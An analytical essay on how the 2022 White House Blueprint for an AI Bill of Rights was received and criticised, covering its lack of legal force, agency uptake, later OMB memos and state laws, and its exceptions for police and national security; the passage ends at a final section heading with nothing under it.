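# Reception and Criticism of the Lander–Nelson AI Bill of Rights Proposal

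## What Lander and Nelson proposed and what the White House published

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on 4 October 2022. The white paper describes how Americans should be protected from harm by AI and other software that makes or shapes decisions about them. A year earlier, OSTP's two leading figures, Eric Lander and Alondra Nelson, had called in the magazine Wired for a "bill of rights" to guard against powerful new technologies. The Blueprint is non-binding, so nobody faces a penalty or a lawsuit for ignoring it. Much of the debate since has been about this lack of legal force, though critics also attacked the Blueprint's exceptions for police and national security, and business groups feared the burden it might bring.

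### The office and its leaders

Lander, a geneticist and mathematician, was the founding director of the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard and lead author of the first paper announcing the details of the human genome. PBS NewsHour's *Senate confirms geneticist Eric Lander as Biden science adviser* (2021) reported that the Senate confirmed him in May 2021 as director of OSTP, a post President Biden had raised to Cabinet rank. Nelson is a sociologist and former Columbia professor. The American Institute of Physics reported that her job, deputy director for science and society, was new. The White House's *President Biden Announces OSTP Leadership* (2022) described her role as bringing social science, including attention to social inequality, into federal science policy. Her role probably helps explain why the proposal dwells on discrimination.

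Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. The office also helps review research budgets and coordinates the work of federal agencies, with a budget of about $8 million in 2023, according to Blevins (2023) in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, an overview for Congress. It cannot make rules. In *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Hendrix (2022) interviewed Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked on the Blueprint during his 15 months as an OSTP adviser. "We don't make laws. We don't make regulations," Venkatasubramanian said, adding that OSTP staff needed lawyers in the room even to talk to regulators. Congress, an agency or the president would have to give force to any rights the office wrote down.

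### The 2021 proposal

*Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (Lander and Nelson, 2021), published in Wired, is mostly about harms from AI. Some come from data that leave people out, as when facial recognition leads to wrongful arrests or a health care algorithm understates kidney disease in African Americans and so keeps them from getting transplants. Others come from data that are accurate enough but reflect an unfair past. A hiring tool that learns from the features of a company's current employees can reject well-qualified women programmers because they don't resemble the existing staff. A mortgage algorithm can pick up the link between zip codes, race and poverty, and perpetuate past housing discrimination.

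Lander and Nelson also asked about privacy and secrecy, such as whether a webcam should track a student's every move during an online exam, and whether people are entitled to know why a lender turned them down. They blamed many of the American failures on unsuitable data, incomplete auditing and development teams that lacked the diverse perspectives needed to foresee the problem. They argued that building AI that harms many people is as unacceptable as building drugs, cars or toys that do.

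Lander and Nelson modeled their proposal on the first ten amendments to the Constitution, which Americans adopted to guard against the powerful government they had just created. The comparison is limited because those amendments restrain government, and courts enforce them. Many of the harms in the article come from private products, and a statement of rights does not apply to those until somebody writes it into law or a contract.

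The proposal offered four candidate rights, as "some possibilities" for discussion:

- to know when AI is helping to decide something that bears on your civil rights or liberties, and how;
- to be free from AI that nobody has carefully audited for accuracy, bias and representative training data;
- to be free from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance at home, in the community and at work;
- to have meaningful recourse if an algorithm harms you.

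Lander and Nelson called listing rights "just a first step" and suggested how government might protect them. The federal government could refuse to buy software that failed to respect the rights, require its contractors to use only technologies that complied, or adopt new laws and regulations to fill gaps. States might do the same. None of these were commitments, but they suggested that a bill of rights could be backed by government purchasing or law.

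The same day, OSTP asked the public for information on biometrics, technologies that identify people or infer things about them from their faces, voices, movements or heart rates. OSTP's *Join the Effort to Create a Bill of Rights* (2021) announced two listening sessions on biometrics that November and six wider public events. The request drew 130 responses, including some from civil liberties groups, software associations and the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

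### The first responses

O'Brien (2021), in *White House proposes tech 'bill of rights'*, called the proposal one of the administration's clearest steps on harmful AI. O'Brien also noted that European officials had already proposed rules banning some uses of AI outright.

The news site Axios argued in *White House science advisers call for an "AI Bill of Rights"* that there is no good way to regulate AI's part in a fair society without first deciding what that society should look like, including how to balance power among individuals, corporations and government. People often make the mistake of expecting technology to solve social problems. Axios warned that it is also a mistake to expect adjustments to the technology to solve them.

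Some of OSTP's own panellists said much the same. The Regulatory Review's *Algorithmic Safeguards For the People and By the People* reported that Jumana Musa, of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, thought debates about which tools police may use would never address the underlying problems of criminal justice. Musa wanted policymakers to ask whether technology was a workable answer at all. Other panellists agreed that deeper change was necessary but expected it to take years, and wanted a digital bill of rights to protect people in the meantime. That seems a fair reply, since the limit Axios had identified on what such a document could achieve was not a reason against writing one.

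In Fortune, Steve Ritter, chief technology officer of the biometrics firm Mitek Systems, supported the idea of an AI bill of rights. In *The U.S. urgently needs an A.I. Bill of Rights*, Ritter (2021) worried that an American bill would leave much of the future to the courts. This concern assumes that courts could apply the bill, but The Regulatory Review said it was unclear what binding effect, if any, the document would have.

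The most specific advice came from Lorraine Kisselburgh, a social scientist at Purdue University, and Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. Both had helped write the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 statement of a dozen principles that more than 300 experts endorsed. In *Next Steps on the U.S. AI Bill of Rights*, Kisselburgh and Rotenberg (2021) asked OSTP for a small number of clear principles without "unnecessary qualifiers, loopholes, and exceptions". They urged the office to build on existing frameworks, work with both parties and act quickly, because earlier ethics statements had done little to curb unfair business practices or government surveillance.

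The delay came anyway, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Support the OSTP AI Bill of Rights*, an appeal to OSTP's director, complained that it was making the United States lose leadership abroad. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that OSTP had needed the time to make everyone in government comfortable with the text and to learn how each agency worked.

### What the Blueprint contains

By the time the Blueprint appeared Lander had left office, having resigned in February over a breach of workplace policy, as Axios' *Biden science adviser Eric Lander resigns after violating workplace policy* (2022) reported. Nelson saw the project through. The document sets out five principles:

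- Safe and effective systems. Developers should consult the people a system will affect, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. They should be prepared not to release it, or to withdraw it.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections. Systems should not produce unjustified differences in treatment or outcome by race, sex, age, disability or any other classification that the law protects. Designers should test for such disparities before and after release.
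- Data privacy. Systems should collect only the data strictly necessary for the context, and people should have a say in how others use data about them. Surveillance tools should face closer oversight.
- Notice and explanation. People should know that a system is in use, and how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
- Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback. People should be able to opt out in favour of a human "where appropriate", and to reach someone who can quickly put errors right.

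The White House's five principles include all four of the candidate rights from 2021 in some form. The privacy principle is broader than the earlier concern with surveillance, and the choice of a human from the outset is new, since the proposal had included only recourse after harm. Having only five principles met Kisselburgh and Rotenberg's request for a small number, but the text did less to meet their request about qualifiers. The words "whenever possible" appear in all five principles, always in a passage about reporting, which is how outsiders would find out whether anyone had complied.

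The principles fill only a few pages of the 73-page document. Most of the rest is a technical companion that explains why each principle matters, what people should expect of a system, and where the principle is already being put into practice. In one example, hundreds of hospitals adopted a model to predict sepsis that, an independent study found, performed worse than its designer claimed and wore staff out with false alarms. In another, a company's cameras marked down its delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost bonuses. At an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), Sorelle Friedler, who led AI policy work at OSTP, described the sections on expectations as a kind of checklist for policymakers and engineers. In *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, the statement that accompanied the release,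 Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) also suggested that parents could use the principles as a set of questions to ask a school about what protected their children.

All of this follows a legal disclaimer. The Blueprint "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", according to OSTP's *About this Document*. It does not change the meaning of any statute or regulation or create rights that anyone can enforce in court, and following it may not be enough to satisfy existing law. The same page exempts lawful police, intelligence and national-security work. These limits are normal for a white paper, whose purpose, as IEEE-USA InSight explained, is to encourage debate and guide more formal policymaking, but they are less normal for a document with "bill of rights" in its title.

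### Which systems it covers

OSTP's *Applying the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* sets a two-part test for what the Blueprint covers: it must be an automated system, and it must have the potential to "meaningfully impact" the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. The Blueprint does not define AI. Rights include privacy, voting and free speech. Opportunities include housing, credit, education and jobs, and critical services include health care and government benefits.

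The first part defines an automated system very broadly, and the second part narrows the scope. An automated system is "any system, software, or process that uses computation" to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, inform how policy is carried out, collect data, or otherwise interact with people. The definition excludes only background infrastructure, such as web hosting and data storage. The US Chamber of Commerce objected to this breadth in a statement that WRAL TechWire carried.

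The Blueprint plainly covers, for example, a tenant-screening tool that scores rental applicants for a landlord. The tool is an automated system because it uses computation to aid a decision, and a bad score can keep an applicant from getting a home. OSTP's *Examples of Automated Systems* names tenant-screening algorithms. The tool is covered whether the score comes from a neural network or a short list of fixed rules.

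A pocket calculator is a better test of the wording. It computes, and a landlord who uses one to check whether the rent would exceed a third of an applicant's income is arguably using it to aid a decision, so it may well pass the first part. It fails the second because division has no meaningful effect of its own on anyone's access to housing. The one-third rule does have such an effect, so software that used the rule to turn applicants away would be in scope, even though the arithmetic would be identical.

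Venkatasubramanian defended this approach to Hendrix by arguing that organisations stretch or shrink the word "AI" to suit themselves. Companies call logistic regression, an old and simple statistical method, AI when they want to sell it and something else when they would rather not discuss it. The drawback of the approach is that someone has to judge in each case what counts as a meaningful effect, and a white paper does not give anyone that role.

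### The enforcement ideas a year later

On the day of the release, the administration also announced a list of agency actions in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2022). Even with these actions, it had made little progress on the enforcement ideas from 2021.

| Idea in the 2021 proposal | Position in October 2022 |
| --- | --- |
| Government refuses to buy products that fail to respect the rights | A promise of future policies and guidance on buying AI |
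| Federal contractors must use technologies that comply | No such requirement |
| New laws and regulations fill the gaps | No position on any bill, though the Blueprint accepts that some protections need new laws; several agencies were drafting or considering rules |

The last row lists actions by federal agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services had proposed a rule against discrimination by algorithms in clinical decisions, and the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, was exploring rules on commercial surveillance. The housing department promised guidance on tenant screening. These agencies were using powers that Congress had already given them, and much of the list was still a plan. Nelson and colleagues called the commitments "only a down payment". The document's publication on 4 October did not change the legal rights of a renter whom an algorithm had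 turned away.

Observers noticed at once that the Blueprint differed from the original proposal. Burke, reporting for the Associated Press, noted that it included no specific enforcement actions. The HR Policy Association's *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) treated the word "blueprint" itself as a step back from the original call. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who admired much of the document, told Hendrix that giving a large advisory paper that title was "probably a communications error". Venkatasubramanian answered that OSTP had never meant the document as a set of laws, and acknowledged that there "may have been" a discussion or two about the title.

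OSTP's lack of power explains why it published no law. It explains less well the absence of conditions on purchasing and contractors, the first two rows of the table. OSTP could not have imposed either by itself, but the president could have pursued both within existing procurement law, without waiting for Congress.

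## Praise, the complaint that it bound no one, and whether agencies followed it

Civil-rights groups welcomed the Blueprint in October 2022, but few thought it was enough. Most used the same statements to ask for enforceable rules.

### What the groups praised and what they asked for

In The Leadership Conference's *AI Bill of Rights Blueprint Can Protect Individuals from Bias and Discrimination* (2022), Maya Wiley, who leads a coalition of more than 230 national organisations, commended the administration for a "major effort". She added that whether the principles worked would depend on how governments put them into practice. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also praised the document, but called for more concrete enforcement, regulation and oversight. It wanted no exceptions, even for police and national security.

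The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, responded similarly in *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022). Its director, Alan Butler, called the principles a significant step and said the White House now had to "build the framework" to put them into practice and make sure that the government's own systems met them.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, had advised OSTP throughout the year of drafting, and the Blueprint cited its research on automated exam proctoring and on software that employers use to monitor staff, according to its *Today, CDT Celebrates Global Encryption Day* (2022). Its president, Alexandra Reeve Givens, praised the attention to the different ways discrimination can occur. But in The Record's *White House releases AI 'bill of rights' blueprint, calling for privacy protections*,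 she said the document would work better if it were built on a comprehensive federal privacy law. She also suggested that the government lead by example, by changing how it buys AI and overseeing how agencies use it.

The Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights law organisation, made the most specific request. In its *LDF Issues Statement on Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2022), it asked the administration to write the principles into agency policy and agreements with federal contractors. Lander and Nelson had suggested much the same for contractors in 2021.

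Little of this criticism appeared in the compilation of praise that the White House (2022) published two weeks after the release. OSTP collected 20 tributes and ended several of the quotations just before the criticism began. It quoted the ACLU's opening paragraph without the call for enforcement, and left out Wiley's warning about implementation and Butler's remark about the framework. Its extract from the Legal Defense Fund stops just before the fund's "deep concerns" about exempting police and national security.

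OSTP even shortened one tribute by ending the sentence just before its criticism. Access Now, an international digital-rights group, had said that the Blueprint could have a monumental impact on civil liberties for Black and Latino people, "but conspicuously omits" other safeguards. The group was especially worried about migrants and asylum seekers.

Besides praise, OSTP's compilation included an appeal from Consumer Reports for Congress to turn the recommendations into law, but it included none of the groups that rejected the whole approach. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project said, "We don't need a blueprint, we need bans" (S.T.O.P., 2022).

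### The "toothless" complaint

Khari Johnson, a writer at Wired, called the Blueprint "toothless against Big Tech". According to Common Dreams' *Biden Takes 'Important First Step' With AI Bill of Rights Blueprint*, Johnson thought it could change how people use algorithms only by steering what government agencies buy and deploy, or by helping parents, workers, policymakers and designers ask tough questions. It had no power over the large companies that arguably do most to shape the technology. Gizmodo's *Biden's 'AI Bill of Rights' Sounds Nice, But That's About It* also pointed to the lack of meaningful enforcement.

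Johnson also described the document as aimed mainly at the federal government. Venkatasubramanian, the former OSTP adviser, told Hendrix that the intended audience was broader. He was probably right about the intention, since the text addresses designers and developers throughout, but this doesn't answer Johnson, because companies in that audience can still ignore the advice.

A stronger version of the complaint is that a bill of rights should guarantee something to particular people, and a guarantee means little if nobody can enforce it. Companies would probably not provide these protections voluntarily. Testing a hiring tool for bias and employing people to hear appeals both cost money, and a firm that does neither can undercut one that does both. On this view, the Blueprint needed legislation to have any effect on the private sector. The Algorithmic Accountability Act and the American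 Data Privacy and Protection Act could have provided some, but both had stalled in Congress.

The point about the title is hard to dispute, though better labelling would have addressed it. The prediction about companies matters more and is plausible, with some exceptions. A firm might follow the Blueprint because it hopes to sell to the government or fears that its software already breaks discrimination law.

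Some supporters accepted that the Blueprint had no legal force and looked for other uses for it. Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, treated it more as drafting material than as a finished bill of rights. In *AI Bill of Rights Provides Actionable Instructions for Companies, Agencies, and Legislators* (2022), he listed dozens of its expectations for others to take up and promised that EPIC would keep pushing for laws to enshrine them.

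### Engler's reply

Alex Engler thought critics like Johnson were looking in the wrong place. "OSTP's work was never going to have teeth," Engler wrote for Brookings. The lasting work of regulation happens in federal agencies, and Engler found that they were already dealing with many of the most serious harms:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), besides its work on surveillance rules, had ordered companies to delete algorithms in response to illegal data practices.
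- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination, had issued guidance on AI hiring software and people with disabilities.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had taken the position that a lender must explain a refusal of credit even when an AI system made the decision.
- The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was leading work on unfair property valuations. The resulting plan called for regulation of automated valuation models, which tend to make larger errors in mostly Black neighbourhoods.

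Engler also argued that regulating sector by sector has advantages over a single broad law, such as the AI Act that the European Union was then negotiating. An agency can treat an algorithm as one part of a wider problem, as HUD did with valuations. It may also work harder on a problem it has chosen, and it can hire technical staff gradually, whereas a broad law might give regulators an enormous task all at once.

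But Engler also found large gaps. No agency had announced anything on the algorithms that set the cost of college for many students. The Blueprint warns against continuous surveillance at work, yet the Labor Department's only project on the subject concerned workers trying to form unions. Federal law enforcement was almost entirely absent.

The White House had also neglected tools it already had. Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, required civilian agencies to list their uses of AI. Twenty months later, most departments had given only each system's name, description and department. Many agencies had ignored a separate request to explain how their legal powers applied to AI. The Environmental Protection Agency replied but suggested it had no relevant authority, although it had regulated air quality models since 1978.

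Engler was right that OSTP's own powers are the wrong test, but the examples are weaker evidence that the Blueprint itself made a difference. When Engler reviewed the agencies' efforts in February 2022, eight months before the Blueprint came out, a good deal of work was already under way. Agencies can use their enforcement powers regardless of OSTP.

### Whether departments followed the Blueprint

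A year after the release, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold of Virginia Commonwealth University searched the public records of the 15 federal departments for mentions of the Blueprint and for work in line with its principles (*Who Followed the Blueprint?*, 2024). Only five departments named it: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve had done work since October 2022 that matched at least one principle, though their footnote lists two exceptions where there should be three.

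The researchers could trace very little of that work to the Blueprint. Much of it continued earlier efforts. The health department had published an AI strategy in January 2021 and a guide to trustworthy AI that September, and the Defense Department's advisers had proposed ethical principles in 2019. The Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI in December 2022, but this was part of its plan to comply with Trump's 2020 order. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 also gave every department a reason to pay attention to AI.

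Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint's effect on departments was "limited to non-existent". They weren't surprised, because departments must answer to executive orders but have no reason to credit advice from an advisory office.

The study is a fair but limited test of the claim that departments followed the Blueprint. The researchers looked only at public documents. An official who used the technical companion to draft an internal policy would have left no trace there, and the researchers say that finding such cases would take extensive interviews. Their search may also have missed some public work. They saw no sign that HUD had focused on bias in algorithms, although Engler had described a HUD-led plan that focused on such bias in home valuations.

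They also left out independent agencies, which provided much of Engler's evidence. The FTC, the EEOC and the CFPB are all outside the 15 departments. The study mentions an April 2023 joint statement by these three agencies and the Justice Department on discrimination by automated systems, but the researchers could not connect it to the Blueprint. The study therefore does not refute Engler's main point, that agencies could regulate AI under existing law, but it weakens any suggestion that the Blueprint prompted them to do so.

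### The campaign to make it binding

By the summer of 2023 President Biden was preparing an executive order on AI, and supporters of the Blueprint saw a chance to make its principles binding. In August nine groups, including the Center for American Progress, the NAACP and the Center for Democracy & Technology, wrote to the White House asking that the order require all federal agencies, contractors and federal grant recipients to follow the five principles, according to The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public* (2023). Under their proposal, agencies and contractors would have to stop using any system that failed to comply. The US Chamber of Commerce resisted the idea.

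Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order listed the Blueprint among the steps the administration would build on. More importantly, Biden used the order to instruct the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which can issue binding guidance to agencies, to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, these were to include practices "derived from" the Blueprint and from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published that January by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

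OMB issued the rules on 28 March 2024 in its memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared the memo's wording with the Blueprint's and found that it clearly borrowed from the Blueprint. The memo's definition of AI that affects rights follows the Blueprint's three categories of rights, opportunities and access almost word for word. Both documents call for testing that shows a system will work in its "real-world context". Sorelle Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memo, so she has an interest in the connection, but anyone can check the matching passages.

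OMB's use of the Blueprint mattered because the NIST framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so one with a high tolerance can follow the framework and do very little. OMB instead named the harms that agencies had to guard against, as OSTP had done in the Blueprint.

From 1 December 2024, a federal agency that used AI to decide who qualified for a benefit had to test the system beforehand, monitor it, tell people when a decision went against them and, where practicable, give them a human to appeal to. An agency that could not meet the minimum practices had to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver. OMB specified that no system was too simple to count as AI, so the requirements covered even logistic regression.

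This was much of what the nine groups wanted from agencies, but OMB narrowed the scope. Its rules on rights applied only where an AI system's output was a principal basis for a decision, whereas the Blueprint covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people. Federal Budget IQ noted that the intelligence agencies were exempt. OMB also largely left out privacy. Friedler and Selbst say the likely reasons are that some officials believed the Privacy Act of 1974 was already sufficient and that a different part of OMB handles privacy.

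The campaign achieved less with contractors and nothing comparable with grant recipients. OMB's rules covered AI that a company supplied to an agency or ran on its behalf, but not a landlord's tenant-screening tool or the software that the same company used to hire its own staff. Wiley's coalition had expected an executive order to have such limits, and The Leadership Conference's *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* (2023) also called for comprehensive legislation.

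The Blueprint was also not the only reason OMB wrote the memo. In 2020 and again in 2022, Congress had told OMB to write guidance on government AI. OMB published a draft only two days after Biden signed the order, so work had clearly begun earlier. Still, the borrowed text is the best evidence that the Blueprint affected government. Lage and colleagues studied only the Blueprint's first year, before that text appeared.

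### What survived January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he gave OMB 60 days to revise its memo. The Blueprint disappeared from the White House website at the same time, along with the rest of the Biden administration's pages, and is now in an online archive of that site.

Neither of Trump's January orders appears to have withdrawn the Blueprint itself, and there is no sign that anyone has formally withdrawn it since. There was little to withdraw, because OSTP had said from the start that the document was not government policy.

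The memo lasted a little longer than the order, until OMB replaced it on 3 April 2025. Friedler and Selbst were struck by how much stayed the same. Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers, publish lists of their AI uses and stop using high-impact systems that did not meet the minimum practices. But OMB dropped several protections for individuals.

| Blueprint principle | OMB's memo of March 2024 | OMB's memo of April 2025 |
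| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe and effective systems | Testing before use and monitoring afterwards | Kept |
| Algorithmic discrimination protections | Agencies must reduce unlawful discrimination and other harmful bias | Agencies must look for possible breaches of civil-rights law and respond appropriately; the words "bias" and "equity" are gone |
| Data privacy | Largely left out | Agencies must look for possible breaches of privacy law |
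| Notice and explanation | Agencies must notify people whom an AI decision harms | Requirement to notify dropped |
| Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback | An option to opt out, and human review on appeal | Opt-out dropped, appeals kept |

The change on discrimination may matter more than the table suggests. Trump has also rejected disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its results, even if no one intended to discriminate. Friedler and Selbst consider this theory much more important for AI than theories that require intent, since algorithmic discrimination is seldom intentional. An agency that follows Trump's view will find less discrimination to correct.

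Some of the structure that survived goes back to Trump's 2020 order, so the Blueprint doesn't deserve credit for all of it. Neither president rescinded that order, and Congress wrote it into OMB's instructions. Friedler and Selbst compared only what the memos required, so their article doesn't show whether any agency switched off a system that failed the test.

### Influence beyond Washington

*The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson* (Hendrix and Tucker, 2026) includes a broader claim. Introducing Nelson at an event that October, Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press called the Blueprint "incredibly influential on AI policy around the world". He had covered the debate for years, but he named no law in his introduction.

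The Blueprint had some influence on state policy. In 2023, Connecticut's Public Act 23-16 required a working group to consider a state AI bill of rights based on the Blueprint. The same year, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to draw on the Blueprint and the NIST framework in their guidelines for buying and using generative AI. Neither measure gave the public a right against a private company, because Connecticut was asking for recommendations and California was regulating its own government.

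Colorado went further in 2024 with a law against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as housing, jobs, health care and education, a list very close to the Blueprint's. EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* describes it as the first broad state law on AI and says it had not yet taken effect amid heavy criticism from the technology industry.

Resemblance is weak evidence of influence, though. Friedler and Selbst point to a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI principles. More than half already included transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, so a legislator could have found most of the Blueprint's ideas in any of those. The claim about the rest of the world is even harder to support, since European officials had proposed their own AI law before Lander and Nelson wrote in Wired. The Blueprint clearly gave some American officials a text to work from, but calling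 it "incredibly influential" would require more evidence.

### Where the groups turned next

With little to hope for from the White House, the groups that had praised the Blueprint put much of their effort into defending state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws against AI harms. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Continues to Oppose Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025) opposed the ban. EPIC reports that such attempts in Congress have so far failed. In December 2025, however, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

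Others want narrower federal laws. EPIC and two other advocacy groups wrote a model bill on chatbots, and EPIC (2026) backed a federal version, the People-First Chatbot Act, when two members of Congress introduced it in July. Wiley's coalition, The Leadership Conference, still wants a broader law. When a Senate committee took up several technology bills in August, the coalition's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026) called the session a missed opportunity and asked for an enforceable law against AI discrimination.

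The coalition's technology centre has also begun to press companies directly. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, urges employers to test hiring tools on their own data, monitor the effects and give workers a say in *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, September 2026), a collection of essays. Much of this repeats the Blueprint's advice, and employers are just as free to ignore it. But Burrows reminds them that their tools must still comply with existing civil-rights law.

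## The exceptions for law enforcement and national security

Even if Congress had enacted the Blueprint word for word, police, military and intelligence agencies could have claimed exceptions. OSTP set these out on the document's second page, before the five principles. Several critics who accepted that a white paper would have no legal force still objected to the exceptions.

### The wording of the disclaimer

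The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy made three separate statements about government agencies:

- The principles do not "prohibit or limit any lawful activity of a government agency". OSTP named law enforcement, national security and intelligence, but the sentence covers every agency.
- Applying the principles "in whole or in part" may be inappropriate for some government missions. OSTP singled out policing, where giving people notice of a system could expose sources and methods.
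- National security and defence need "alternative, compatible safeguards". OSTP left these to the AI ethics policies that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies already had, which the Blueprint could inform "where feasible".

The exceptions give police less freedom than they give the military. OSTP added that agencies remain subject to the courts, to privacy and civil-liberties oversight, and to existing policies such as Executive Order 13960, President Trump's 2020 order on government AI, which doesn't cover national security or defence. However, OSTP counted "certain law enforcement and homeland security activities" as national security without listing them, so it is unclear which policing falls into that category.

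Under the disclaimer, a principle might not apply to police at all. A later passage, which the White House also published online as *Relationship to Existing Law and Policy*, is milder. It suggests that police may have to protect civil rights through "alternate mechanisms", but in a manner consistent with the principles.

OSTP also addressed policing in the rest of the document. It classed criminal justice as a "sensitive domain", like health and education, where people deserve extra protection. It said that no automated system should directly affect a criminal sentence without human consideration. Where the stakes are high, it said, agencies should use only models whose behaviour they can fully explain in advance, and developers should consider limited waivers of trade secrecy so that outsiders can examine the code. Its list of covered systems includes predictive policing, licence plate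 readers and live facial recognition, especially at peaceful protests. In effect, OSTP set stricter expectations for criminal justice than for most other fields, but also said that police might not have to meet them.

### What an exception adds to a document that binds nobody

The disclaimer has almost no legal effect. Even without it, an FBI office could have ignored all 73 pages without breaking any rule. In Brookings' *The AI Bill of Rights makes uneven progress on algorithmic protections*, Engler drily called the nonbinding principles "especially nonbinding to law enforcement".

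Critics were more worried about the message the exemption sent. Jerome Greco supervises digital forensics at the Legal Aid Society in New York, which represents criminal defendants. At a Brookings Institution event on 5 December 2022, he called the exemption the most disappointing part of the document. He doubted that police would have followed the principles anyway, but thought an explicit exemption "emboldens them" because they are so used to avoiding accountability.

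Damien Williams, who writes about technology and its values on the blog A Future Worth Thinking About, was similarly concerned that companies could learn from the loopholes. Williams learned while working at the research institute SRI International that firms study government white papers for clues to what funding agencies will want.

Both arguments are plausible, but neither Greco nor Williams cited a police force or company that had relied on the disclaimer. A more concrete risk was that officials would copy the exceptions into binding rules. They later did so for national security, but not for federal police.

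### The argument for starting with the police

Critics of the exceptions point first to evidence of harm. ReNika Moore, director of the ACLU's Racial Justice Program, said in a press release quoted by The Record that the harms in policing and national security were well documented, and more common and severe for marginalised groups. People's liberty is also at stake. For these reasons, the ACLU wanted no "loopholes or carve-outs".

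The Blueprint itself supports much of this. OSTP described an algorithm that kept sending police to neighbourhoods they already visited often, even when crime was higher elsewhere, because it learned from earlier arrests and its own predictions. Another system put people on a watch list for gun violence without explanation. A tool for assessing federal prisoners overestimated the risk that some groups of colour would reoffend.

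Greco explained why courts often fail to catch such errors. Police may use facial recognition to find a suspect, place that person's photograph among those of similar-looking people, and ask a witness to choose. The defence can challenge the witness's choice. But if prosecutors never present the facial recognition match as evidence, the court holds no hearing on whether the match was reliable. Venkatasubramanian, the former OSTP adviser, made the same point to Hendrix about investigative tools in general, including software that separates mixed DNA samples. He said there were many known concerns about police AI and "very little governance". This weakens the disclaimer's assurance that courts would still oversee agencies where the principles did not apply.

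The critics could also point out that the government has more control over its own conduct than over anyone else's, since the FBI works for the president while OSTP could only advise a landlord. Engler, writing for Brookings, said the federal government has the most direct control over the public sector's use of AI. Yet he found almost no rules for federal law enforcement, and no law enforcement representative spoke at the Blueprint's launch. He doubted that federal police would limit facial recognition unless the White House or their own agencies ordered it.

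Police and intelligence agencies should have come first if the harms are this serious and the government can act on them directly. Harlan Yu, who runs Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, said at the Brookings event that many of the protections were most necessary in these areas. In Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint*, Nicol Turner Lee, who moderated the event, called the carve-out perhaps the document's greatest limitation. The Blueprint left out airport security and border officers as well as police. She wanted OSTP to publish an addendum on law enforcement or bring the relevant federal agencies under the Blueprint.

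Greco also argued on historical grounds that a bill of rights with an exception for the police departs awkwardly from the original Bill of Rights, because four of the original ten amendments (the Fourth, Fifth, Sixth and Eighth) restrain the power to search, prosecute and punish.

The argument is strong for federal police but weaker for local police and national security agencies. Much of the evidence concerns local forces, such as the Chicago police, who kept the watch list, and the president does not command them. There is also less evidence of harm from national security uses than Moore's statement implies. OSTP gave no example of harm from military or intelligence AI. Secrecy may be part of the reason, and is a good argument for outside checks, but it makes it harder to support the claim that these harms are well documented.

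### Williams's count

According to Williams in A Future Worth Thinking About, 14 of the text's 16 uses of "law enforcement" and 10 of its 11 uses of "national security" concern reasons those needs might override the principles.

The totals are correct, and the other numbers are nearly right. The number for "law enforcement" is 13. The other three uses describe police surveillance, a housing authority whose cameras supplied footage to police, and databases that few people can check for errors. For "national security", 10 is right if it includes two descriptions of separate federal rules. The eleventh use is in a summary of OSTP's job.

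Counting the phrase "law enforcement" makes the Blueprint look softer on the police than it is, because the phrase appears in most of the exceptions but is missing from much of its criticism of policing. OSTP used "criminal justice" more than a dozen times, often while asking for extra protection, and its examples of predictive policing don't contain "law enforcement."

Williams had a stronger case on the military. OSTP pointed to the Defense Department's own ethical principles instead of examining any harm from military AI. Williams objected that those principles cover matters such as transparency and unintended bias but not a system's purpose. A weapon could meet them if engineers could explain exactly why it killed someone.

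### Whether the Blueprint normalises surveillance

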